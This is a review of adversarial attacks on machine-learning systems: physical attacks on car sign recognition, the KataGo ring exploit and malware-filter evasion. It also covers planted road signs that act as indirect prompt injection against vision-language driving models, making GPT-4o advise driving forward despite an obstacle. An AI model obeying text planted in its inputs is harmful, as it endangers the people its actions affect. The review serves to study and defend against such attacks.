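This guarantee holds whatever attack method is used, but 0.64 is a short distance. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, it is less than half of one step out of 255 per value. A limit of 8/255 per value allows a distance of about 12, nineteen times as far. More noise can extend the radius, but it also makes the images harder to classify. Because the method estimates the probabilities from a finite number of noisy copies, the certificate also has a small chance of being wrong.

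A certificate guarantees only that nearby images get the same answer, and that answer may be wrong. The 2021 survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* describes the Shadow Attack, which defeats certified defences by making changes that are larger than the certified radius but still look natural. The defence then certifies a wrong answer. The guarantee still holds, but anyone who took the certificate as evidence that the image had not been tampered with would be misled.

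Adversarial training is similarly limited because it protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. A network trained against small changes to every pixel may have little resistance to a large change in a few pixels, let alone to a sticker on a road sign. Adversarial training also takes much longer than ordinary training. With seven PGD steps per batch, it requires eight gradient computations instead of one.

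Adversarial training is harder to use on vision-language models, which take both pictures and text and are far larger than the networks in these experiments. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews the available defences and finds that adversarial training still works in tests, but it scales poorly with model size and its protection against one threat model doesn't carry over to others. The paper concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that matter for deployed vision-language models.

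## Traffic-sign recognition in production cars

Researchers can use traffic-sign recognition to test whether attacks on image classifiers also work on commercial products. A camera behind the windscreen films the road, a neural network finds and labels the signs in each frame, and other software selects which results to show on the dashboard or send to the cruise control. An attacker without access to the car's computer has to change the scene in front of the camera, and the change has to work from many distances and angles as the car approaches.

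Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the US offered camera-based sign recognition. Yet researchers had tested most of their attacks only on research models.

### Tape on a speed-limit sign

The security company McAfee published the best-known test on production cars in February 2020. Its researchers first computed stickers that made their own webcam-based sign classifier misread a 35 mph sign as 45 mph. They then showed signs with stickers to two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, which used the EyeQ3 camera system from the Israeli supplier Mobileye. The attack worked almost immediately, and the camera read the 35 mph sign as 85 mph.

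The team then removed stickers to see when the effect would stop. The camera still sometimes read 85 when only a two-inch strip of black tape was left, lengthening the middle bar of the 3. According to The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit*, the tape succeeded in 25 of 43 runs, or 58%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 72%. These runs were part of 125 on a Model X over four days, with various arrangements of stickers.

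The car sped up only after the driver double-tapped a lever, which set the cruise control to the speed limit that the camera had misread. The car was accelerating towards 85 mph when the driver braked at about 50. Stumpf (2020), in *Here's What's Really Going on in That Video of a Tesla*, pointed out that the cruise control also responded to the car in front, so the tape could not make a Tesla ram stopped traffic.

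Mobileye replied that the altered sign could fool a person too. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, the company did not consider this an attack and said it had not designed the camera for autonomous driving. Its point about fooling a person has some force, because an altered sign is adversarial only if its right reading is still 35, and a 3 with a longer middle bar does look more like an 8. McAfee had already said that many people who saw the sign hadn't noticed any change, but it ran no proper study of drivers. A driver who did misread the digit could also judge the limit from the road itself, and few roads that look like a 35 mph road have a limit of 85.

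The tape also makes the test weaker evidence that laboratory attacks carry over to products. The first stickers worked on a camera whose internals the team didn't know. But if a plain strip of tape had the same effect, the camera may just have been bad at telling an altered 3 from an 8, and the computed stickers may have exploited only that weakness.

Mobileye had taken a similar position on another test, in which researchers used a drone to project a sign. *Spoofing Mobileye 630’s Video Camera* describes the target as an off-the-shelf driver-assistance product. *Signs from above* reports that the company saw no flaw in a system that accepted an image of a street sign as a street sign. The article's author objected that no human driver would have accepted the projected sign, which made it harder to argue that a person could make the same mistake.

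McAfee also tested a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera. The tape did not fool it, though McAfee called this testing very limited. Tesla said it would not fix the problem in the older hardware. Stumpf estimated that about 50,000 Teslas were vulnerable. The same EyeQ3 chip was in up to 5.7 million cars of all makes, but he knew of no such test on other makes.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

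Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years to find out how common such weaknesses are. The four were among five models they name (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but they agreed with the manufacturers not to say which. One car recognised only STOP signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which gave the team five pairs of car and sign. The speed-limit sign was for 25 mph.

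The team tested hiding attacks, in which stickers on a real sign keep the system from detecting it. They chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because these had transferred between research models in the physical world. None of the attacks' creators had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the creators. They computed each attack on two freely available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, as stand-ins for the unknown models in the cars. They tried the resulting six versions on five pairs of car and sign, driving past the sign three times for each of the 30 combinations.

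| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Worked when built on YOLO v5 | Worked when built on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 5 pairs | 1 of 5 pairs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 5 pairs | 0 of 5 pairs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 5 pairs | 0 of 5 pairs |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, both in all three runs and both against the STOP detection of the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against research models. FTE had the highest transfer rate between research models and had fooled one production car of an unnamed model in its creators' own test, but it failed on all four cars. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate and worked in one combination. Transfer rates between research models were therefore a poor guide to whether an attack would work on a car.

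With only three runs per combination, an attack that succeeds half the time will fail all three in one case out of eight, and one that succeeds 63% of the time will do so in 5% of cases. The paper argues that further testing is unnecessary where results don't vary, but this isn't convincing for any single combination. However, the 28 unsuccessful combinations failed in all 84 runs, so attacks with a high success rate can't have been common among them.

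The team also tested under narrow conditions, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons between one and four. Nobody knows how the attacks would perform at road speed, at night or in rain. The team estimates that its results cover at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and the team tested only one model from each of four.

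The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% also involves two different measurements. The papers that introduced the attacks mostly reported the share of video frames, or of short stretches of road, in which a detector missed the sign. Wang and colleagues counted whole drives, and an attack succeeded only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. An attack can therefore make a detector miss the sign in many frames and still fail by Wang and colleagues' measure.

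### What happens when the car remembers a sign

The difference between the two measures is especially large if the car stores what it has detected. To test for this, Wang and colleagues parked each car, held up a sign for one to three seconds and hid it. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there, even after 60 seconds. Ordinary object tracking, which follows an object from frame to frame, typically keeps an object for at most three seconds after losing sight of it. Wang and colleagues call the effect spatial memorization because the car remembers the sign until it passes the sign's location, however long that takes.

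For a car with such a memory, a single detection is enough. A hiding attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack, which makes the system detect a sign that isn't there, needs to succeed only once. If the moments are independent, and fⱼ is the attack's chance of success at moment j out of m, then

chance that a real sign stays hidden = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

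chance that a false sign appears = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

Over a drive with ten independent moments, a hiding attack that succeeds 90% of the time at each moment keeps the sign hidden throughout in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of drives. An appearing attack that succeeds only 10% of the time at each moment produces at least one false sign in 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of drives. The hiding attack therefore succeeds in about half as many drives, even though its success rate at each moment is nine times as high.

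Moments in a real drive aren't independent, because two frames a fraction of a second apart are almost the same picture. A detector that misses the sign in one will probably miss it in the next. If all ten moments succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would work in 90% of drives and the appearing attack in 10%, the same as their frame-by-frame rates. The rates for real cars must lie somewhere between these and the rates for independent moments.

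A slower car has more chances to detect a sign. A car covers the last 30 metres before a sign in about 13 seconds at 5 mph, the test speed, and in just over two seconds at 30 mph. If one second is enough for the car to store a sign, it has about 13 chances to detect it at 5 mph and only two at 30 mph. A hiding attack with a 90% success rate at each chance would then succeed in 25% of drives at 5 mph and 81% at 30 mph. On this model, the team's slow driving made the attacks look less dangerous than they would be on a road.

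Wang and colleagues used formulas of this kind to re-score the three attacks on research models. They printed the attacks, filmed them outdoors at distances up to 30 metres, and calculated the chance that each would hide a STOP sign throughout a car's approach at 25 to 35 mph. The table gives the results for the model each attack was built on and the average across six other models.

| Attack | Share of success per frame, own model | Calculated for the whole approach | Share of success per frame, other models | Calculated for the whole approach |
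|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

An attack's success over a whole approach depends most on the distance at which it works worst. Against its own model, RP2 hid the sign in every frame from 25 to 30 metres away, but in only 10% of frames from 5 to 10 metres. A car that remembers the signs it detects would very probably have detected this one on the way past. Against other models, RP2 had a lower average success per frame but no such gap, so its whole-approach score was better than against its own model.

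The comparison between hiding and appearing attacks can reverse when success is counted over a whole approach instead of by frame. Against its own model, SIB's hiding version succeeded in about three times as many frames as its appearing version, but the calculated success for a whole approach was 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for appearing. Against other models, it was 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing. These percentages are calculated assuming a memory like the one in the cars, and the team never drove a car past SIB's false signs to check them.

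For the four cars, the calculated 11% to 14.5% is at least close to the measured 6.67%. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low figure. It can't be the only reason, because the car without this memory resisted all six attacks, and the two attacks that worked were against a car that had it.

The scoring rule may explain part of this. The team counted an attack on a STOP sign as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it, so a brief detection may have been enough to defeat the attack, even in the car without a memory. The two successes are harder to explain. At 5 mph, the stickers had to hide the sign for many seconds, three times in a row, so that car's detector must have missed the altered sign almost every time. Detectors evidently differ a lot between cars. The team speculates that the manufacturer may have tuned this car's detector to avoid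 false alarms or been slow to adopt newer models, but they couldn't inspect it.

McAfee's tape made the system read one speed limit as another, rather than hiding a sign or creating one. The effect of memory on such attacks depends on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one. If it does, the last reading before the car passes a speed-limit sign determines the result. Wang and colleagues left this question to future work.

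### False signs on two commercial systems

If making a detector see a false sign is easier than hiding a real one from it, appearing attacks should work much better on real cars. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an appearing attack called DiffSign in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. DiffSign uses an image generator to make pictures that a detector labels as a traffic sign but that are meant to look like graffiti or advertising to people. In a survey of 121 people, 21% took DiffSign's pictures for real signs, compared with 90% for genuine ones.

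The team tested two commercial systems from leading car brands on a sunny afternoon. They placed the printed pictures in front of the car or off to the side and drove past ten times in each scenario. An observer in the back seat checked whether the car displayed a 5 km/h limit or, in one of the cars, a "Children Crossing" sign. The team cleared the system's memory between runs. DiffSign succeeded in 97% of drives, though the paper doesn't break the figure down by car, sign or position.

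The memory argument predicts the gap between 97% for false signs and 6.67% for hidden ones, but memory may not be needed to explain the 97%. In the model with ten independent moments, an appearing attack needs to succeed only about 30% of the time at each moment to reach 97% over a whole drive. DiffSign's false speed limit did far better than that frame by frame, succeeding in 97.7% of frames on sunny days against the research model it was built on and in 84% against a second model. If it did as well against the detectors in the cars, it would have succeeded in most drives even without memory.

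The two studies can't show how much of the difference comes from memory, because they used different attacks and signs, and DiffSign may simply transfer better. In a simulation on eight research detectors, DiffSign had an average success rate of 82.7%, while the older SIB attack reached 98.6% on its own model but only 17.0% on average. Isolating the effect of memory would require running hiding and appearing versions of the same attack on the same cars, ideally with equal success per frame.

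A single detection may be enough to put a false sign on the dashboard, but a car must detect the sign early enough to brake for it. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in simulation, where DiffSign's false STOP sign made the car stop in all ten runs. The older appearing attacks, including SIB, never made it stop. According to the team, the simulated car detected SIB's false sign only at short range, too late to affect its driving.

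On research models, the false STOP sign succeeded in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. Ma and colleagues argue that a car that stores detected signs would still display the false sign at night, because one detection is enough, but they tested the commercial systems only in sunshine.

### Driving models that read text

The systems in these cars can only choose from a fixed list of signs. Some experimental driving systems instead pass the camera images to a vision-language model and ask it in words what the car should do. Such a model can read any text in the scene and may treat it as an instruction. An attacker may then succeed with an undisguised sign that people can read and would ignore. Security researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection" for planting instructions in material that a model will process as part of its task.

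In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on DriveLM, a research system that answers a series of questions about six camera images before it chooses an action. In one scenario, the car is standing at a crosswalk with pedestrians in front of it and should brake. The attacker knows the task and the instructions given to the model, but not the model's internals. The attack succeeds if the model outputs the action the attacker wants.

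Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, planted signs succeeded on 81.8% of the images the team had used to design them. The table shows results on new images and how often each model gave the attacker's chosen answer when there was no planted sign. The last two rows are from a small robot car with another robot blocking its way, where the right command was to stop.

| Test | GPT-4o, no attack | GPT-4o, planted sign | InternVL, no attack | InternVL, planted sign |
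|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveLM, new images | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign beside the obstacle | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

InternVL, a smaller open model, gave the attacker's answer on a third of the DriveLM images even without the sign, so the sign had much less effect than the 51.3% suggests. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to fool because it recognises text better. This is a guess, since the comparison covers only two models, but if it's right, driving models could become more vulnerable as they get better at reading.

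In the robot test, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision, then recommended moving forward because the sign indicated that this was safe. GPT-4o had therefore detected the danger, so a better object detector would not have prevented the error.

None of these tests used a production car. DriveLM ran on still images, and the robot results count the commands the model gave for photographs from the robot's camera. As with ordinary sign recognition, such figures may not match what happens over a whole drive, though they aren't necessarily too high. In the same study's simulated drone landings, planted signs succeeded 68.1% of the time in the basic test and 92% when the model controlled the simulated flight, according to The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car*.

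Attacks on these models can work without words. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) put computed patterns on advertising panels in a driving simulator. They tested three research systems at a crosswalk with a pedestrian and on a highway beside a concrete barrier. The systems recommended the dangerous action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the patterns. One system, Dolphins, mentioned the pedestrian in its descriptions of 21.2% of crosswalk frames, down from 92.3% without the patterns.

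This study also measured how long the errors lasted, which matters more in a car than the average error across frames. The longest unbroken run of wrong recommendations averaged between 6.2 and 7.8 frames, with frames taken half a second apart. A safeguard that waits for three to five frames to agree would not have stopped runs of this length.

However, the reported frame counts are hard to reconcile with the car's speed and viewing distance. The highway car drove at 85 km/h, and the billboard came into view at about 80 metres, which the car covers in 3.4 seconds. That is enough time for about seven frames, but the paper reports 8 to 12 per trial. The attacks were also not tested outside the simulator.

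### Stereo cameras and the record of crashes

A car can also brake for an obstacle whose distance it has misjudged. Stereo systems use two cameras side by side, find the same point in both pictures, and calculate its distance from how far it shifts between them. If a pattern repeats evenly, as stripes do, the program may match a stripe in one picture with its neighbour in the other and get the wrong distance.

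The University of Florida's September 2026 press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* describes an attack that uses this ambiguity. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the system behind it underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle by enough to trigger automatic braking. They found the weakness in both conventional algorithms and neural networks. Sara Rampazzi, who led the work, said the problem can also arise without an attacker, for instance from the stripes of a fence. The team tested its defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at a closed site. The release gives no success rates, speeds or numbers of runs, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

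McAfee, Wang and colleagues, Ma and colleagues, and the press coverage of the tape test mention no crash traced to an altered or false sign. In Beene (2020), *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1*, McAfee's Steve Povolny called it "quite improbable that we'll ever see this in the wild" before cars became truly autonomous. The production cars in these tests all had a driver who could brake. The lack of reported crashes is weak evidence that none has happened, though, because investigators would have to suspect an attack to look for one, and an attacker could remove the tape or switch off the projector before they arrived.

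## A superhuman Go program beaten by weak opponents

Programs that play the board game Go are far better than any human player, so attacks on them can test whether systems stop failing under attack as they improve. Image classifiers and traffic-sign detectors are at best about as good as people at their tasks, so they might fail under attack only because they aren't yet good enough.

### How KataGo plays

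In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Players may pass, and the game ends after two passes in a row. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo is a free Go program released in 2019. Its neural network takes a position and gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It follows a promising line of play to a new position, gets the network's estimate for that position, and uses it to update the scores of the moves that led there. Each such step is called a visit, and more visits make KataGo stronger. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Training adjusted the network until its move probabilities matched the results of the search and its estimates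 matched who won.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the strongest KataGo network of that year played like a weak professional without search and better than any person with more than 128 visits per move. They put its rating with 512 visits over 600 Elo points above that of the best human player, a gap that predicts about 97 wins in 100 games. The estimate is indirect because it relies on KataGo's results against other programs, one of which had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. It assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A will beat C.

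### Training an opponent against a frozen copy

An adversarial policy is a way of acting that makes another agent in the same environment perform badly. The team wanted to find one that beats KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its parameters or gradients, and KataGo could not learn during the attack. No perturbation budget applies because the attacker can only make legal moves and doesn't alter an image or a board.

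The attacking program started with a random network and played about a million games against frozen copies of KataGo. It trained only on its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo instead of imitating it. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The program would have learned little from always losing, so the team started it against early, weak versions of KataGo. Each time it won often enough, they moved on to a stronger version or gave KataGo more search.

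The first successful attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. Under the computer scoring rules used in KataGo's training, a player gets no points for an area that still contains a few enemy stones, even if those stones could easily be captured. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of the games.

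The first attack arguably exploited only a scoring technicality. The team blocked it by forbidding KataGo to pass in most situations, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it learned a different strategy. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, far more search than KataGo needs to be superhuman. Training the second attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 data-centre graphics processor, about 14% of the computing that the team estimated for KataGo.

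### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The second attacker first places a small group of stones that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a closed ring of stones, which Go players call a cyclic group. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and lowers the estimate only when it is too late, often one move before the capture. In a game the team analysed in detail, KataGo could still have saved the ring more than 100 moves after the attacker began to surround it. A person who had played for a few months might have found the saving moves.

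Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself was the problem by comparing pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. The difference broke the ring without changing the best moves or the safety of any group. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs have difficulty evaluating ring-shaped groups, which are very rare in normal games.

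Search only partly makes up for the network's errors, because it relies on the same network. If the network rates a ring of stones that will be captured as safe, every line of play that stops before the capture gets too high a score. The team took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight.

However, the attacker also improved as it trained against deeper search. It learned to set traps in which KataGo's last chance to escape came earlier, on average 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4. The fully trained attacker won 72% of 50 games against KataGo with 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from just under 60% to just over 80%. Even with a billion visits, KataGo did not find a correct move in any of five positions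 taken from games it had lost with a million visits.

### Why amateurs beat the attacker

The attacker plays Go badly. A novice on the team beat it as both Black and White. On KGS, a public Go server, it played over 2,300 games and was ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. This shows that the attacker wins by exploiting a specific weakness that people don't share, not by being a stronger player. The attacker was at some disadvantage against people because its search assumed they would reply like KataGo, but the team doubts that a better model of human play would have helped much.

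People can also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records. Without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team hadn't set up. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically any human or machine. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the strategy is simple enough for an amateur to copy.

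Without further training, the attacker rarely beat other programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even this is remarkable for a beginner-level player, since the best people almost never beat these programs. People using the strategy did much better, and players outside the team beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai with it. An experienced player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a blog post about the work, thought that all these programs misjudge the same final positions. In his view, people did better because they can adapt when another program replies differently, while the attacker had memorised particular sequences for reaching those positions against KataGo.

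### Three defences and their new attackers

The programs that Wang's team attacked had not been built to resist such attacks, so Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They expected Go to favour the defender because the attacker has few possible moves and because making a Go program robust needn't reduce its ordinary skill, whereas making an image model robust can reduce its ordinary accuracy. They made their attacks adaptive by training new attackers against each defended program.

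KataGo's developers had already introduced the first defence in December 2022. From then on, a small share of the program's self-play games, initially 0.08%, began from positions where the ring attack was under way, and the original attacker soon stopped winning.

The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training, in which the team alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of building up from small neighbourhoods. Wu had proposed that convolutional networks learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large rings.

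The table shows how often new attackers won. The cost column gives the total computing used to produce each attacker as a share of the computing used to produce the program it attacked.

| Defence | Attack | Cost | Attacker's win rate, by KataGo's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Stone gift | 6% | 91% at 512 |
| Ring positions in training, to December 2023 | Ring | 13% | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
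| Ring positions in training, to May 2024 | Ring | 9% | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, final attacker of the series | Ring | 26% | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 5% | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 467% | 78% at 65,536 |

In the new stone-gift attack, KataGo gave away two stones to set up a recapture, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

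More search lowered every attacker's win rate, though by very different amounts. The final attacker of the series still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so nine rounds of training plus search had not solved the problem. The separately trained attacker in the fifth row almost stopped winning at 4,096 visits.

The attacker's 59% win rate in the fourth row is lower than that of the ordinary KataGo network of 2022, which beat the same defended program in 66% of games at 4,096 visits. The older network won by playing better Go, because the extra training had weakened the defended program somewhat. Someone who only wanted to beat the defended program could have downloaded the older network. The attacker's wins matter because they come from the defended program making a mistake that an amateur would avoid.

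Tseng and colleagues define a program as human-robust if there is no point at which a person of ordinary skill, without knowing what happens next, could take over and consistently get a substantially better result. None of the defended programs met this standard. Against the ring attacks, a person could capture the small group inside the ring in time.

The vision transformer also loses to these attacks, so convolutional networks aren't the only cause. Even the original attacker, which had never trained against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The new attacker won 78%, but it had used more than four times as much computing as the transformer's fairly short training, so the result doesn't show that a transformer can be beaten with little computing. Self-play is the remaining possible cause, and FAR.AI, the research institute behind much of this work, also names it in *Beyond the Board*.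 A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely see a ring under attack, and its opponent will misjudge the ring in the same way.

The nine rounds did show that defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. Training the defender took 282 GPU-days, compared with 5,114 for the attackers. Tseng's team therefore thinks that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program. But every attacker in the series used some kind of ring, and KataGo had to learn to stop each variation almost separately, whereas a person who can stop one can stop practically all of them.

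### KataGo since 2024

KataGo is still improving. Its training site announced a very strong new large network in April 2026, and AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in *Transformers Are Here* that KataGo's new transformer networks play better and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The older networks are also still in use. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat, uses one from the same family as the networks that Tseng's team beat in 2024. Greater strength doesn't show whether the new networks can handle rings. To find out, someone would have to train a new attacker against them, because they may resist all the known ones.

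### From Go to other systems

KataGo shows that a system with superhuman average skill can still have simple weaknesses. The evidence is mixed on whether better systems tend to be harder to exploit. An older version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to a program that made random legal moves. Against the 2022 network, the most successful attack of this crude kind won 45% of games when KataGo had the black stones, and almost none once KataGo searched a little.

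The ring attack followed the opposite pattern. As Tseng's team trained their vision transformer, it became both stronger and more vulnerable to the original attacker. One early version of KataGo also resisted that attacker better than later versions did, but the team's expert didn't think it had detected the trap. It seemed to make many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the ring.

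Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness is this hard in Go, it will probably be harder in less orderly settings. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that skill will make a system robust. It is weaker as a prediction about any particular system, because the Go programs that lost to the ring attack probably all learned by similar self-play, which makes them closer to one case than to half a dozen independent ones. Wang and colleagues say that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. They suggest that the methods used to train strong poker and Stratego programs, or training against a varied population of opponents, may produce more robust systems, but they didn't test these.

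Go also gives the attacker unusual opportunities, because a game lasts for hundreds of moves and the attacker can steer it towards positions the program has rarely encountered. The original ring attack never worked on boards smaller than 12 by 12. The attacker could also practise for a million games against an opponent that never changed. A company could make an attack much harder by limiting queries, watching for repeated probing or updating its system, unless an attack learned on a public system also works on the company's system.

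Finding the weakness took 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single GPU. To the team's knowledge, nobody had used it against KataGo before, although many players had studied with the program since 2019. But once the attacker had found it, a person could learn it from game records and use it without a computer.

Researchers have since looked for ways to find such weaknesses with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations where an agent plays badly and doesn't need to train an attacker first. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that generate sequences of game moves. One of its attackers always picks the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. Such methods could show whether other capable systems have weaknesses like KataGo's,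 which the Go results alone can't establish.

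## Malware and phishing filters facing real attackers

Malware and phishing filters face attackers who make money by getting past them. Nobody made money by beating the Go program KataGo, so researchers had to build its attacker themselves. Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or locking files for ransom. A phishing page imitates a company's website so that visitors type their passwords into it. The page's author loses income when a filter blocks it, so he has a reason to look for ways around the filter, whether or not he knows that it uses machine learning.

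### From a file to a score

Many malware classifiers judge a file from its contents, without running it. The antivirus maker Cylance described the process in SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*. A parser first extracts the file's features, which can be anything measurable about it, such as its size or the text it contains. An algorithm then turns the features into a score, and the product blocks the file if the score is too high.

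Suppose a simple classifier adds up the weights of a file's features, positive for those common in malware and negative for those common in harmless programs, and converts the total into a probability that the file is malicious. A malicious file with a total of 3 gets a probability of 95%. If its author adds harmless content whose features have weights totalling −4, the total falls to −1 and the probability to 27%, although the malicious code still works.

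Programs are also harder to classify than pictures. According to Help Net Security's *A single malware file can outweigh an entire AI dataset* (2026), one program can exceed 40 GB, and malware authors pad files to slow inspection. Steps that run consecutively can be far apart in the file, but most AI models work best when related information is close together.

### Changing a program that must still run

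A perturbation budget doesn't suit malware, because the altered program only has to keep working. Changing a few bytes at random may break it, while adding millions of bytes that never run may leave it working.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024), a study of Windows malware detectors, states the attacker's problem in a more suitable form. Let z be a malicious file and f the detector, with f = 1 for malware and f = 0 for harmless files. The attacker looks for a sequence of changes T such that

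f(z) = 1, f(T(z)) = 0, and T(z) behaves in the same way as z

Each change an attacker makes to malware must keep the program working. The attacker can't simply calculate which feature values would get the lowest score from the detector, because there may be no working program with those values.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) lists four constraints on attacks that alter a program to evade a classifier. The attacker must be able to make the necessary changes, and the changes must survive routine clean-up of the file before classification. The altered program must also keep its behaviour and look plausible to an analyst. Researchers use automated tests to check that the behaviour is the same, but these tests can miss some differences.

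*DroidBreaker* (2026), a study of Android malware detectors, disputes the last two requirements. It argues that clean-up is harder than earlier papers claimed and that no learned malware detector yet does it. It also argues that nobody has tested the plausibility requirement empirically. This matters for measured results, because an attack that fails a strict plausibility test may still work against a filter whose files no person looks at.

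Some changes are also harder for attackers to make than others. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) points out that off-the-shelf tools can add material to a program automatically, while some kinds of removal need the source code. A criminal who rents malware may not have that code. The paper therefore defines a threat model by a set M of permitted changes, and writes P ≤ P′ if those changes can turn program P into program P′.

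This ordering suggests a defence. If a detector's score never falls as a program moves up the order, no change in M can turn a flagged program into an unflagged one. For example, if M contains only additions, the detector must ignore every sign of harmlessness that an attacker could add, so it may flag more harmless programs. The guarantee does not cover changes outside M.

### The video game that Cylance's model trusted

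In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber reported that its researchers had found a simple way to evade Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network. The model had a strong bias in favour of files from one video game. SC Media traced the bias to Cylance's decision to put some of the game's files on a list of approved programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms. When the researchers added text from the game to known malware, the model usually rated it as benign.

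The reported success rates for the bypass differ. SecurityWeek gives over 83% of 384 malicious files. The researchers, quoted in TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, claimed close to 90% of 384 samples and all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official warning about the flaw, gives about 85%, but adds that the bypass worked only 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests. Even a 50% bypass rate is very high for a filter. If each file has an independent 50% chance, an attacker who prepares four files gets at least one through 94% of the time.

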